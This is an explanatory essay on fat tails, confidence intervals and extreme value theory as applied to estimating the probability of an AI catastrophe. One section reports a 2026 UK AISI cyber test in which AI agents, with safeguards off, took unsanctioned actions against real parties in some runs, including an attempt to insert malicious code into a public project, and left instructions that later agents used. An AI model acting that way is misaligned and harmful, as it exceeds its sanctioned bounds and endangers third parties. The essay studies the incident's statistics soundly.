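# Fat-tailed risks and the limits of confidence intervals in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

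## What a probability of catastrophe and a confidence interval claim

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm above a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies try to estimate the probability of such an event, and they often give a number with a range around it, much as a polling company gives a candidate 42%, plus or minus 3. Pollsters can justify their range because they question a thousand people drawn from millions, no voter counts more than once, and an election soon checks the result. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have none of these advantages, so their range can look far more precise than their knowledge justifies.

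A probability of catastrophe means little without a threshold of harm and a time period. "A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" could mean a 10% chance that AI kills a million people by 2035, or a 10% chance that it kills everyone by 2100. Raising the threshold can only lower the probability, and lengthening the period can only raise it. So people can give the same probability and still disagree, or give 1% and 20% and hold the same view of the future because they are answering different questions.

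### Whether it happens, and how bad it is

"Will AI kill a million people before 2050?" is a yes-or-no question, so a forecast needs only a single probability. "How many people will the next serious AI accident kill?" has a number as its answer, so a full forecast is a distribution that gives a probability for every possible death toll. Since a yes-or-no event has no tail, the term "fat tail" describes only the second kind of forecast.

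A probability of catastrophe is the probability that harm exceeds some threshold. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, holds that under fat tails there is no defined "disaster". Harms range from small to enormous without a natural break, so the estimator has to choose the threshold.

The word "probability" also has two meanings. A frequency is the share of a long run of similar cases in which something happens, such as the share of flights that crash. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 30% would think £3 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. Two well-informed people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic error.

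Any probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is a credence, or degree of belief, since nobody can rerun the years up to 2050 and count how often a catastrophe occurs. It isn't arbitrary, because frequencies can inform it and a forecaster's past record can support it. In a good record, about 30% of the claims to which she gave a 30% probability came true. But her record will come from questions about elections and product launches, so it is only indirect evidence of how well she judges something that has never happened.

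### Thin tails and fat tails

The survival function of a quantity X, written P(X > x), gives the probability that X exceeds a given level x. The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where the function gives the chance of living past age x. The tail is the part that covers large values of x, and its important property is how fast it falls as x increases.

If the heights of men in some country follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, then about one man in 44 is taller than 189 cm, one in 740 is taller than 196 cm, and one in 32,000 is taller than 203 cm. Each extra 7 cm divides the probability by a larger number, first 17, then 43, then 110. The probability of a man being 350 cm tall, twice the mean, has more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. A distribution whose probabilities fall this fast has a thin tail, and measuring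 a few hundred men is enough to learn nearly everything about how tall men get.

Deaths in wars behave differently. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Its middle estimates are about 15 million deaths for the First World War and about 73 million for the Second, with a range of 48 to 85 million for the Second. The Second World War was thus nearly five times as deadly as the First and more than 24,000 times as deadly as the smallest conflicts on the list. Anyone who took the First World War as the worst case in 1938 would have greatly underestimated how deadly a war could be. A longer record would have helped, because the same list puts the Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China at about 38 million deaths, roughly half the toll of the Second World War and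 a much larger share of the people then alive.

A quantity is fat-tailed when its survival function falls roughly as a power of x. In the simplest case, above some minimum level m,

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where α is the tail index. Doubling x multiplies the probability by the same factor, 2 to the power −α, however large x already is. With α = 2, an event twice as large is a quarter as likely. With α = 1 it is half as likely, and with α = 0.5 it is still about 71% as likely. A smaller α means a fatter tail. (Taleb uses "fat tails" a little more broadly, for extremely thick tails as well as for power laws, on the ground that data often cannot separate the two.)

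As *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) sets out, a power law has a finite mean only if its exponent α exceeds 1, and a finite variance only if α exceeds 2. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and in practice the average of the observations never settles. The mean number of deaths in a war cannot be infinite, because a war's death toll cannot exceed the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb make this point about their own data, whose tail is so heavy that the mean looks infinite at first glance.

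Published exponents are not always comparable, because some researchers fit a power to the survival function and others to the density, the curve that gives the relative likelihood of each size. For a power law, the density's exponent is larger by one. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives an exponent of about 1.48 for deaths in disasters of all kinds. The fitted law has a finite mean if 1.48 is the power of the survival function, but an infinite mean if it is the power of the density, since α is then 0.48.

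The tail index matters for the yes-or-no question too. Suppose harmful AI events arrive independently, at an average rate of λ a year. The probability that at least one exceeds a threshold u within T years is

1 − exp(−λ × T × P(X > u)).

In an invented example, two events a year each kill at least 10 people, the threshold is a million deaths, and the period is ten years. If the tail index α is 1, the probability of at least one event reaching the threshold is about 0.02%. If α is 0.5, it is about 6%, some three hundred times higher for the same number of events. No AI event has killed people on the scale of a war, so a tail index for AI harm has to be assumed or taken from other hazards.

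### Three kinds of range

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, if the method's assumptions hold. If a hundred laboratories each drew a sample and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, and no laboratory could tell from its own figures whether its interval was one of them. Because the 95% describes the method, it does not justify the very common reading of a published interval of, say, 4% to 14% as a 95% probability that the true value lies between 4% and 14%.

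Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval has a stated probability of containing the unknown quantity, given a prior, a model and the data. The prior is a distribution that describes what the analyst believed before she saw the data, and the model describes how the data arise. She combines the prior and the model with the data using Bayes' rule. The result is a credence, so a colleague who starts from a different prior can get a different interval from the same data.

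The expert spread is the range of answers that different experts give. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the spread runs from 1% to 40%. No procedure guarantees that the truth lies inside it. A larger sample narrows a confidence interval, but a sixth expert can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged. Experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistake, so a narrow spread doesn't show that they are right. Reports print all three kinds of interval as "a range", often without saying which one they mean.

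### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own over many steps. The agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

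Ten in 122 is 8.2%. A common way to put a confidence interval around such a share is the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. It collects every true rate p for which the observed share would be unsurprising, meaning that the gap between them is at most 1.96 standard errors:

|0.082 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 122).

The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. These are the lowest and highest values of p for which the observed 8.2% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p.

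A credible interval for the same data is almost identical, at about 4.5% to 14.5%, if the analyst starts from a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she had instead expected such behaviour to be rare, as firmly as if she had already watched 98 clean runs, her interval would be roughly 2.5% to 8.2%. Both intervals depend on her choice of prior, though that choice is less obvious when the prior is flat.

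What the Wilson interval covers is sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having seen only some of the cases. It covers that properly only if the runs were independent and shared one underlying rate, and there is good reason to doubt both. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single model, Mythos 5, and the other two to one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from the company that makes Mythos 5, puts that model's share at nine of its 43 runs. Separating the models gives this:

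| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% is an average across models, weighted by how many runs AISI gave each one. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had held, about 25 would have included unsanctioned actions.

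The runs also affected one another. One agent left behind public messages, accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity. Because of this dependence, the 122 runs hold less information than 122 independent runs would. If they held only as much as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. The figure of 61 is arbitrary, and the right one cannot be worked out from the published counts.

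Even a perfect interval would apply only to runs like these. The agents faced one hard challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, though some agents also behaved this way with correct instructions. The rate might be close to zero on an easier task but not on one with higher stakes. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

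The safeguards were off, so the 8.2% may not apply to products on sale. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic concluded the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. This is plausible, but it is a company's judgement of its own product and doesn't measure how often an agent would get past the safeguards.

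The rate for later models is harder to estimate, because the July 2026 runs could not include them. Evidence from models of the same period is mixed. Anthropic restarted the agent from a particular point in the record of the incident, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. These percentages are not comparable with the 8.2%, since every replay begins partway through a run that went wrong. The gap between models suggests a fault peculiar to Mythos 5, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, rebuilt the test in simulation and found similar results in models from several providers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. A later model's rate could plausibly be well above or well below the interval.

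The 8.2% is also the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, whether or not the action caused serious harm. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. To turn 8.2% into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would have to multiply it by the probability that such an action succeeds, and then by the probability that a success leads to many deaths. The 122 runs provide no basis for estimating the second of these probabilities. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, so it would be rash to assume that either probability is zero.

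All these gaps appear in a count of a fairly common behaviour, in a test whose designers could inspect each run. An estimate for an AI catastrophe has three deeper problems. First, the severity of harm may have a fat tail, so that the events that matter most are missing from the record. Second, records are sparse. AISI had ten cases to count, but there has been no AI catastrophe with a million deaths. Third, the estimate may suffer from model error, meaning that the assumptions used to compute it are false, as the assumption that the 122 runs were independent was. More data of the same kind will shrink sampling error but won't correct a false assumption. Fat tails can cause trouble even where the record is long because, as Taleb complains, most standard statistics rest on theorems designed for thin tails.

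## How fat tails make averages and their intervals unreliable

An analyst with a record of AI incidents might estimate the average harm per incident using a common interval, the sample mean plus or minus two standard errors. She might then multiply that average by the expected number of incidents to get the expected harm (the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability). If harm per incident has a fat tail, her average will usually be too low and her interval too narrow.

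### What the usual interval assumes

For n observations with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the interval runs from

x̄ − 2s/√n to x̄ + 2s/√n.

The quantity s/√n is the standard error, an estimate of how far the sample mean typically lies from the true mean. The 2 (more exactly 1.96) comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations from one distribution is approximately normal even if harm itself is not, provided that the distribution has a finite variance and n is large enough. The theorem includes no general threshold for n.

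Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, points out that the usual confidence interval for a mean relies on the sample's standard deviation being close to the true one and the sample mean being close to normally distributed. Heavy tails can make both approximations poor, even when the variance is finite.

The Pareto distribution is the pure power law given earlier, P(X > x) = (m/x)^α. With the minimum m set to 1, the average of X raised to the power k, known as the k-th moment, is

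E[X^k] = α / (α − k) if α is greater than k, and infinite otherwise.

Setting k to 1 gives the mean, α/(α − 1). Setting k to 2 gives the mean square, which is used to calculate the variance. When α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean for the interval to contain. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply. When α is between 2 and 3, the theorem applies, but the third moment is infinite and the distribution of the sample mean approaches a normal distribution slowly.

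Low tail indices occur in several kinds of real data. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists exponents for the density, and subtracting one gives tail indices of about 1.3 for the populations of American cities, 1.2 for the number of calls that telephone customers receive, 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans and 0.8 for the intensity of wars. Eight of the paper's twelve fitted exponents imply an infinite variance, though it treats some of its fits as unconfirmed.

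### A hundred events with a tail index of 1.25

A Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 1.25 has a mean of 1.25/0.25 = 5 and a median of 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74. About 87% of events fall below the mean.

In n events, the typical largest is n^(1/α), the size that one event in n exceeds on average. For 100 events that is about 40. The share of the true mean that comes from events larger than x is x^(−(α − 1)), and putting the typical largest in place of x gives

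share of the mean beyond the typical largest event = n^(−(α − 1)/α).

For 100 events this is 100^(−0.2), or about 40%. So 2 of the 5 units in the true mean come from events larger than 40, and about 37% of records of 100 events contain none that large.

A record that follows the distribution about as closely as 100 events can shows the effect on the interval. Its largest event is (101/1)^0.8, its second largest is (101/2)^0.8, and so on down to (101/100)^0.8. The largest is then 40 and the median 1.74, both typical of 100 draws from this distribution. The sample mean is 3.3, the standard deviation 5.0 and the standard error 0.50. The usual interval therefore runs from about 2.3 to 4.3 and excludes the true mean of 5, even though the record is not an unlucky one.

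Large events raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so a record that lacks them has an average that is too low and a standard error that is too small. The resulting confidence interval is too narrow, which gives the analyst false reassurance about the risk of large events.

Now suppose a 101st event has a size of 500, which only about one event in 2,400 exceeds. The sample mean rises to 8.2, and the interval now runs from −1.7 to 18.1, even though no event can be smaller than 1. The interval now includes the true mean, but only because a disaster has already happened.

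Samples like this one keep the method right on average. If a thousand analysts each collected 100 events, the expected average of their estimates would be 5, the true mean, but most estimates would be too low and a few would be far too high. Anyone estimating the harm from AI has only one record, so a method that is right on average can still give them an estimate that is far from the truth.

More data helps, but slowly. To reduce the share of the mean that comes from events larger than the largest one a sample typically contains from 40% to 4%, the analyst would have to increase the sample 100,000-fold, from 100 events to ten million.

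### How often the interval misses

Statisticians measure the real coverage of an interval by simulation. They choose a distribution whose mean they know, draw thousands of samples, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the mean. Nominal 95% intervals should contain it 95% of the time.

Peng (2004), in *Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution*, did this with 500 samples of 1,000 observations each, drawn from distributions with power-law tails. Müller used 20,000 much smaller samples for each case. The table gives some of their results for the usual interval.

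| Simulation | Distribution | Observations per sample | Real coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | Fréchet, α = 1.5 | 1,000 | 78% |
| Peng | Fréchet, α = 1.8 | 1,000 | 87% |
| Peng | Fréchet, α = 2.2 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Müller | Pareto, α = 2.5 | 50 | 86% |
| Müller | Pareto, α = 2.5 | 500 | 92% |
| Müller | 95% narrow normal, 5% lognormal | 50 | 81% |
| Müller | Student's t, α = 3 on both sides | 50 | 95% |

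The Fréchet distribution has the same kind of upper tail as the Pareto. At α = 1.5, even with a thousand observations, the interval contains the true mean only 78% of the time, so it misses more than four times as often as it should. Coverage falls as α falls, so it should be below 78% at α = 1.25. A reader can check this by repeatedly drawing samples of random numbers evenly between 0 and 1, raising each number to the power −0.8, and counting how often the usual interval contains the true mean, 5.

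The Pareto rows from Müller show that finite variance doesn't guarantee a reliable interval. With 50 observations, the usual interval was on average only 62% as long as correct coverage required. The mixture may be closer to a real record of incidents, since 95% of its observations are small and similar and the other 5% vary widely. The usual interval's coverage for the mixture is only 81%, even though the mixture has finite variance and no power-law tail.

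The last row shows that heavy tails make the usual interval miss the mean too often when the tails are lopsided. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has equally heavy tails on both sides, and the usual interval covers its mean as often as it should. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) likewise finds that the usual interval does best on a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution. Errors in financial returns can be roughly symmetric, but death tolls cannot, because they range from zero to billions.

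A common remedy is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data and measures how much their averages vary. But resampling cannot produce an event larger than the largest in the data. For the Pareto with α = 2.5 and 50 observations, Müller's two versions of the bootstrap raised coverage from 86% to only 89% and 91%. Estimates of rare-event probabilities have the same weakness. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tests the bootstrap on a probability of about one in 100,000. Coverage stayed above 90% with thin-tailed inputs, but with heavy-tailed inputs it was far too low whenever the sample had fewer than ten million observations.

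Peng and Müller offer better repairs. Each models the largest observations separately, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events larger than any observed. Peng's method restores coverage to about 94% at α = 1.5, though the upper end of its interval is sometimes enormous. Müller's raises coverage to about 95% for the Pareto with 50 observations, but only to 88% for the mixture. Both methods assume that the far tail approximately follows a power law. Müller cites a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that without some such assumption, a sample of any size provides no information about the mean, even if every moment exists.

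### How much data would be enough

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how quickly averaging reduces error. He takes the mean absolute deviation M(n), the average distance between the sum of n observations and its expected value, and writes

M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2 − κ)).

The number κ is 0 for the normal distribution and approaches 1 for the fattest tails that still have a mean. The typical error of the sample mean is M(n)/n. Averaging 100 normal observations reduces this error to 10% of its value for a single observation. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.25, Taleb puts κ at 0.771 for 100 observations, so the error falls only to about 42%. If the distribution's minimum is 1, its true mean is 5, and the sample mean misses it by 2.3 on average.

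He regards any κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable. A Pareto distribution with α = 4 has a κ of 0.21 after 100 observations, even though its variance and third moment are finite.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) state that a Pareto distribution with α near 1.13 needs 10^14 observations for its sample mean to gain as much reliability as 30 observations give for a normal distribution. They use that α for the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. They were writing about forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, in reply to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis.

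The figure matches the entry for α = 9/8 in a table in Taleb's book, but that table describes stable distributions, not Pareto distributions. When the variance is infinite, sums of fat-tailed quantities approach a stable distribution, as other sums approach the normal. The comparison also assumes equal scale parameters and requires the same absolute error. Under those terms, a fat-tailed distribution needs more observations both because it starts with a much larger error and because it converges more slowly. If each distribution only has to reduce its own initial error by the same proportion, the required number is 30^(α/(2(α − 1))), which is far smaller.

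| α | Observations for the same absolute error as 30 normal ones (Taleb) | Observations for the same proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 79 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 737 | 164 |
| 1.25 | 1.88 million | about 4,900 |
| 1.125 | 1.86 × 10^14 | about 4.4 million |

Taleb has also given 10^11 and "> 10^9" for nearly the same case, so the exact number deserves little weight. But both columns rise steeply as α approaches 1, and even 4,900 serious incidents is more than most hazards provide.

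Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also suggest treating any variable with α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, because its sample mean will be too unstable. They call this a conservative heuristic and do not derive the cut-off. Müller's simulations at α = 2.5 suggest that the cut-off is sensible for records of 50 events, where coverage is 86%, and rather strict for 500, where it is 92%. The rule concerns forecasts of the mean, and Taleb and his colleagues argue that other properties of a fat-tailed variable, such as the tail index, can be quite stable.

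The world's population limits any death toll, so the variance is always finite and the central limit theorem eventually applies, but estimating the mean well may take far more events than any realistic record contains. Suppose that the smallest event kills 10 people, α is 1.25, and the distribution stops at 8 billion deaths. The mean is then about 50 deaths and the standard deviation about 28,000, so the standard error would fall to a tenth of the mean only after some 32 million events.

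### Why AI harm might have a fat tail

Everything so far takes the fat tail as given. One way that such a tail arises is through exponential growth at an uncertain rate. Suppose that a harm starts at size 1 and grows for t years at an average rate r, so that its final size is X = e^(rt). If r follows an exponential distribution with mean g, the probability that r exceeds a given level falls by the same factor with each equal step up. Since X exceeds x when r exceeds (ln x)/t,

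P(X > x) = e^(−(ln x)/(gt)) = x^(−1/(gt)).

This is exactly a power law with tail index α = 1/(gt), even though the growth rate itself has a thin tail. As growth continues, α falls and the tail gets fatter. If the mean rate g is 0.4 a year, α is 2.5 after one year and 1.25 after two. After two and a half years, α reaches 1 and the distribution's mean becomes infinite.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo use this mechanism to explain why small errors in estimating an epidemic's growth rate lead to enormous errors in estimating its death toll. They simulate a million growth rates that look unremarkable on a graph. When they exponentiate these rates, one of the resulting values is far larger than the rest.

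The same arithmetic would apply to any AI harm that spreads by copying, such as malicious software that installs itself on new machines. It would stop applying when the software ran out of vulnerable machines or people intervened. Whether the final toll has a fat tail over the range that matters depends on how late that happens, which can't be calculated from the formula.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a different mechanism, based on a quantity c that affects an AI system's behaviour, such as the computing power used to train it or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical value c\*, the system stays in a safe state and does no harm. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. If c varies at random around c\*, harm is usually zero and occasionally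 very large.

Whether this produces a power law depends on how harm varies once c exceeds c\*. In one version of the model, harm grows without bound as c approaches c\* from above, in proportion to (c − c\*)^(−q) for some positive q. Harm then exceeds a large y only if c is above c\* by less than an amount proportional to y^(−1/q). The probability of this is also proportional to y^(−1/q), which is a power law with tail index 1/q. The assumption is strange, though, because it makes a system just past c\* more dangerous than one far beyond it.

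In Perrier's main example, by contrast, the system's displacement grows as the square root of c − c\*, so extreme harm requires c to be far above the critical value c\*. If harm is proportional to the displacement, it can have a fat tail only if c does. The threshold therefore explains a sudden jump from no harm to some harm, but in this example it doesn't explain the fat tail.

Perrier calls the construction a toy model and does not test it on data. The growth-rate argument, when applied to AI, is also a model of harm rather than a measurement of it. Both give reasons to take the possibility of fat tails seriously, but neither provides a tail index that an analyst could put into a formula.

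### Telling a power law from a lognormal

If the growth rate were normally distributed, its exponential would follow a lognormal distribution. Every moment of a lognormal is finite, and its tail eventually falls faster than any power of x. Over the range covered by a record, however, a lognormal can look the same as a power law.

*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) tests this with artificial lognormal data whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 2. A standard goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, failed to reject the power law until the sample exceeded about 300 observations. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes a more direct comparison, the likelihood-ratio test. The analyst fits both distributions and takes the ratio of the data's likelihoods under each. If chance could easily have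 produced a ratio that far from 1, the data don't show which distribution fits better.

The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto distribution matters little for the average. In a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of about 2, roughly 85% of observations fall below the mean, compared with 87% for the Pareto with α = 1.25. In Müller's simulations with 50 observations, the usual interval covered the mean of a lognormal only 90% of the time. An analyst who cannot decide between the two distributions should therefore distrust the interval whichever one is right.

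The choice between a Pareto and a lognormal distribution matters a great deal for the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that a Pareto with α = 1.25 and a lognormal with a standard deviation of 2 on the natural log scale agree on the size that one event in 100 exceeds. The probability that an event exceeds a hundred times that size is about one in 32,000 under the Pareto and about one in 540,000 under the lognormal. Both curves might fit a record of a few hundred events well, yet their probabilities for these much larger events differ by a factor of 17.

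Taleb argues that a single extreme observation can rule out a thin tail, but no number of ordinary ones can establish it. For example, the fall in Argentina's stock market on 12 August 2019 made the tail look much fatter in one day. Justifying the opposite revision would take many quiet years. A short record of mild AI incidents is therefore weak evidence that severe ones are rare.

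## Estimating extreme events from historical records

Taleb and colleagues point out that Dutch engineers design dykes for extreme sea levels, not the average one. The engineers estimate those extremes with extreme value theory. An analyst with a fat-tailed record of deaths can use the same theory to model only the largest events, without trying to estimate the average.

### Peaks over threshold

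The analyst chooses a high threshold u and keeps only the events that exceed it. She fits a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which those events exceed u, and extends the curve to sizes nobody has yet seen.

The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ, in the same units as the harm, and a shape ξ (the Greek letter xi). In a fat tail ξ equals 1/α, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If n_u of the n recorded events exceed u, the probability that a new event exceeds some larger size x is

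P(X > x) = (n_u/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The first factor is the share of recorded events above the threshold. The second is the probability that an event above the threshold also exceeds x. When σ equals ξu, the second factor becomes (x/u)^(−α), the pure power law.

A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the choice of curve. For a large class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, however the smaller events are distributed. The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be.

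Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. They set u at 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated ξ at 1.62 and σ at about 1.17 million. With these values, the formula gives a 6.7% chance that an epidemic on such a list kills more than 10 million people. Five of the 72 did, or 6.9%, so the curve fits well there. For more than a billion deaths, the formula gives 0.4%. This figure is an extrapolation beyond the data, because the deadliest epidemic in the record, the Black Death, killed about 137 million people.

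If the threshold u is too low, the analyst fits the curve to events that don't belong to the tail, and if it is too high, she has too few events left. Analysts often plot the average excess against the threshold, because the graph rises in a straight line where the tail is a power law. They can also raise u and refit, since ξ should stay about the same once the curve fits the tail.

### How quickly the tail index can be learned

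For a pure power law, there is a simpler way to estimate ξ. The Hill estimator divides each of the k events above u by u, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, and averages the results:

ξ ≈ (1/k) × the sum of ln(x_i / u).

The average of the natural logarithm of X/u estimates ξ because the logarithm follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the standard error of the average over k events is approximately ξ/√k. The logarithm also limits the influence of any single disaster. An event a thousand times the threshold adds 6.9 to the sum, only ten times as much as an event twice the threshold.

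Suppose an analyst has 20 events above her threshold and estimates ξ at 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√20, or 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.15. That interval includes both distributions with a finite variance and distributions with an infinite mean.

The probability that an event above the threshold is at least a thousand times the threshold is 1,000^(−1/ξ). With ξ at 0.8, that is about 1.8 in 10,000. Across the interval for ξ, the probability ranges from about 2 in 10 million to 2.5 in 1,000, a more than ten-thousandfold difference.

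Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that an analyst can learn tail parameters quickly even when she cannot learn the mean, because the errors in a tail parameter have thin tails. They are right about the tail index, α. The Hill estimator's proportional error is 1/√k for any α, where k is the number of events above the threshold, so 100 such events give an error of 10%. When α is 1.25, the sample mean needs thousands of events to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

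But a probability far out in the tail depends exponentially on α. In the example, α is 1.25 with a standard error of 0.28, and an error of that size changes the estimated probability of exceeding a thousand times the threshold by a factor of about 7. To estimate that probability to within a factor of two with 95% confidence, the analyst would need about 600 events above the threshold. An analyst with a modest record can therefore establish that a tail is fat but still know very little about the chance of a catastrophe.

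That example understates the uncertainty because it assumes a pure power law that starts exactly at u. If the analyst also has to estimate the scale σ, the standard error of ξ rises to roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. With 20 events and ξ at 0.8, the interval runs from about 0 to 1.6. A shape of 0 means a thin, exponential tail, so the analyst could not use 20 events to distinguish a thin tail from one with an infinite mean.

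### What the record of wars supports

Wars provide a longer record. Cirillo and Taleb listed 565 conflicts and fitted a tail distribution to the 331 with more than 25,000 casualties. They estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, so α, which is 1/ξ, is about 0.67, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.80. When they rescaled each toll to the 2015 world population, their estimate of α fell to 0.63.

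Ancient death tolls are often little more than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much their results depend on them. They let each toll vary at random between the lowest and highest published estimates, and the estimate of ξ barely changed. They also ran 100,000 trials, each time deleting at random up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of these trials.

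Deciding what counts as one war is harder. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, which creates enormous single events. Cirillo and Taleb considered cutting long conflicts into 25-year pieces but conceded that any such length is arbitrary.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found a similar tail index using a different dataset, which covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts only battle deaths. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. The density's exponent is 1.53, so α is about 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. This estimate and Cirillo and Taleb's are both well below 1, but they aren't fully independent because the datasets overlap in the wars of the last two centuries.

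Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century, plus or minus one percentage point, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (about 16.6 million). Applying the fitted power law directly, with a new war every 1.91 years, gives about 37%. Moving the power law's exponent, α, up or down by one standard error changes that to 23% or 55%, so the one-point margin leaves out most of the uncertainty.

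Clauset has also projected how long it will be until a war causes a billion battle deaths, sixty times the Second World War's total. The magazine Nautilus reports that his median estimate is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that such a war happens within 400 years and a 95% chance that it happens within 11,000.

All of these forecasts assume that the process producing wars doesn't change. Many historians and political scientists think it did change after 1945, beginning a period they call the long peace. Clauset counts five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But when he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them included a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer such wars, so an unchanged risk would often produce a long peace.

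The relative peace since the Second World War could reflect either luck or a real fall in the risk of war. Clauset calculates that it would have to last another hundred years before anyone could distinguish it statistically from luck. In his section on war in *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo likewise gives no statistical weight to a few peaceful decades, because the gaps between great wars are so long. Extrapolating from the historical record assumes that the risk stays constant, and a record of nearly two centuries is too short to test that assumption.

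Knowing why wars grow might justify the extrapolation better than the fit does. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied annual battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. The factor was 1 in 44% of cases, though they suspect that many of these are artefacts, because the data often spread a conflict's total deaths evenly over several years. In the other cases the factor varied enormously, and a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same size. Multiplying such factors year after year produces a few gigantic wars, while models without escalation did not produce wars large enough to match the record.

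Civil wars and wars between states showed no detectable difference in their escalation factors overall, but civil wars have produced fewer very large death tolls. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. An analyst who saw only small and medium-sized conflicts could easily miss this and extend her curve smoothly past the size at which civil wars begin to de-escalate.

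### Epidemics, where the record is thinner

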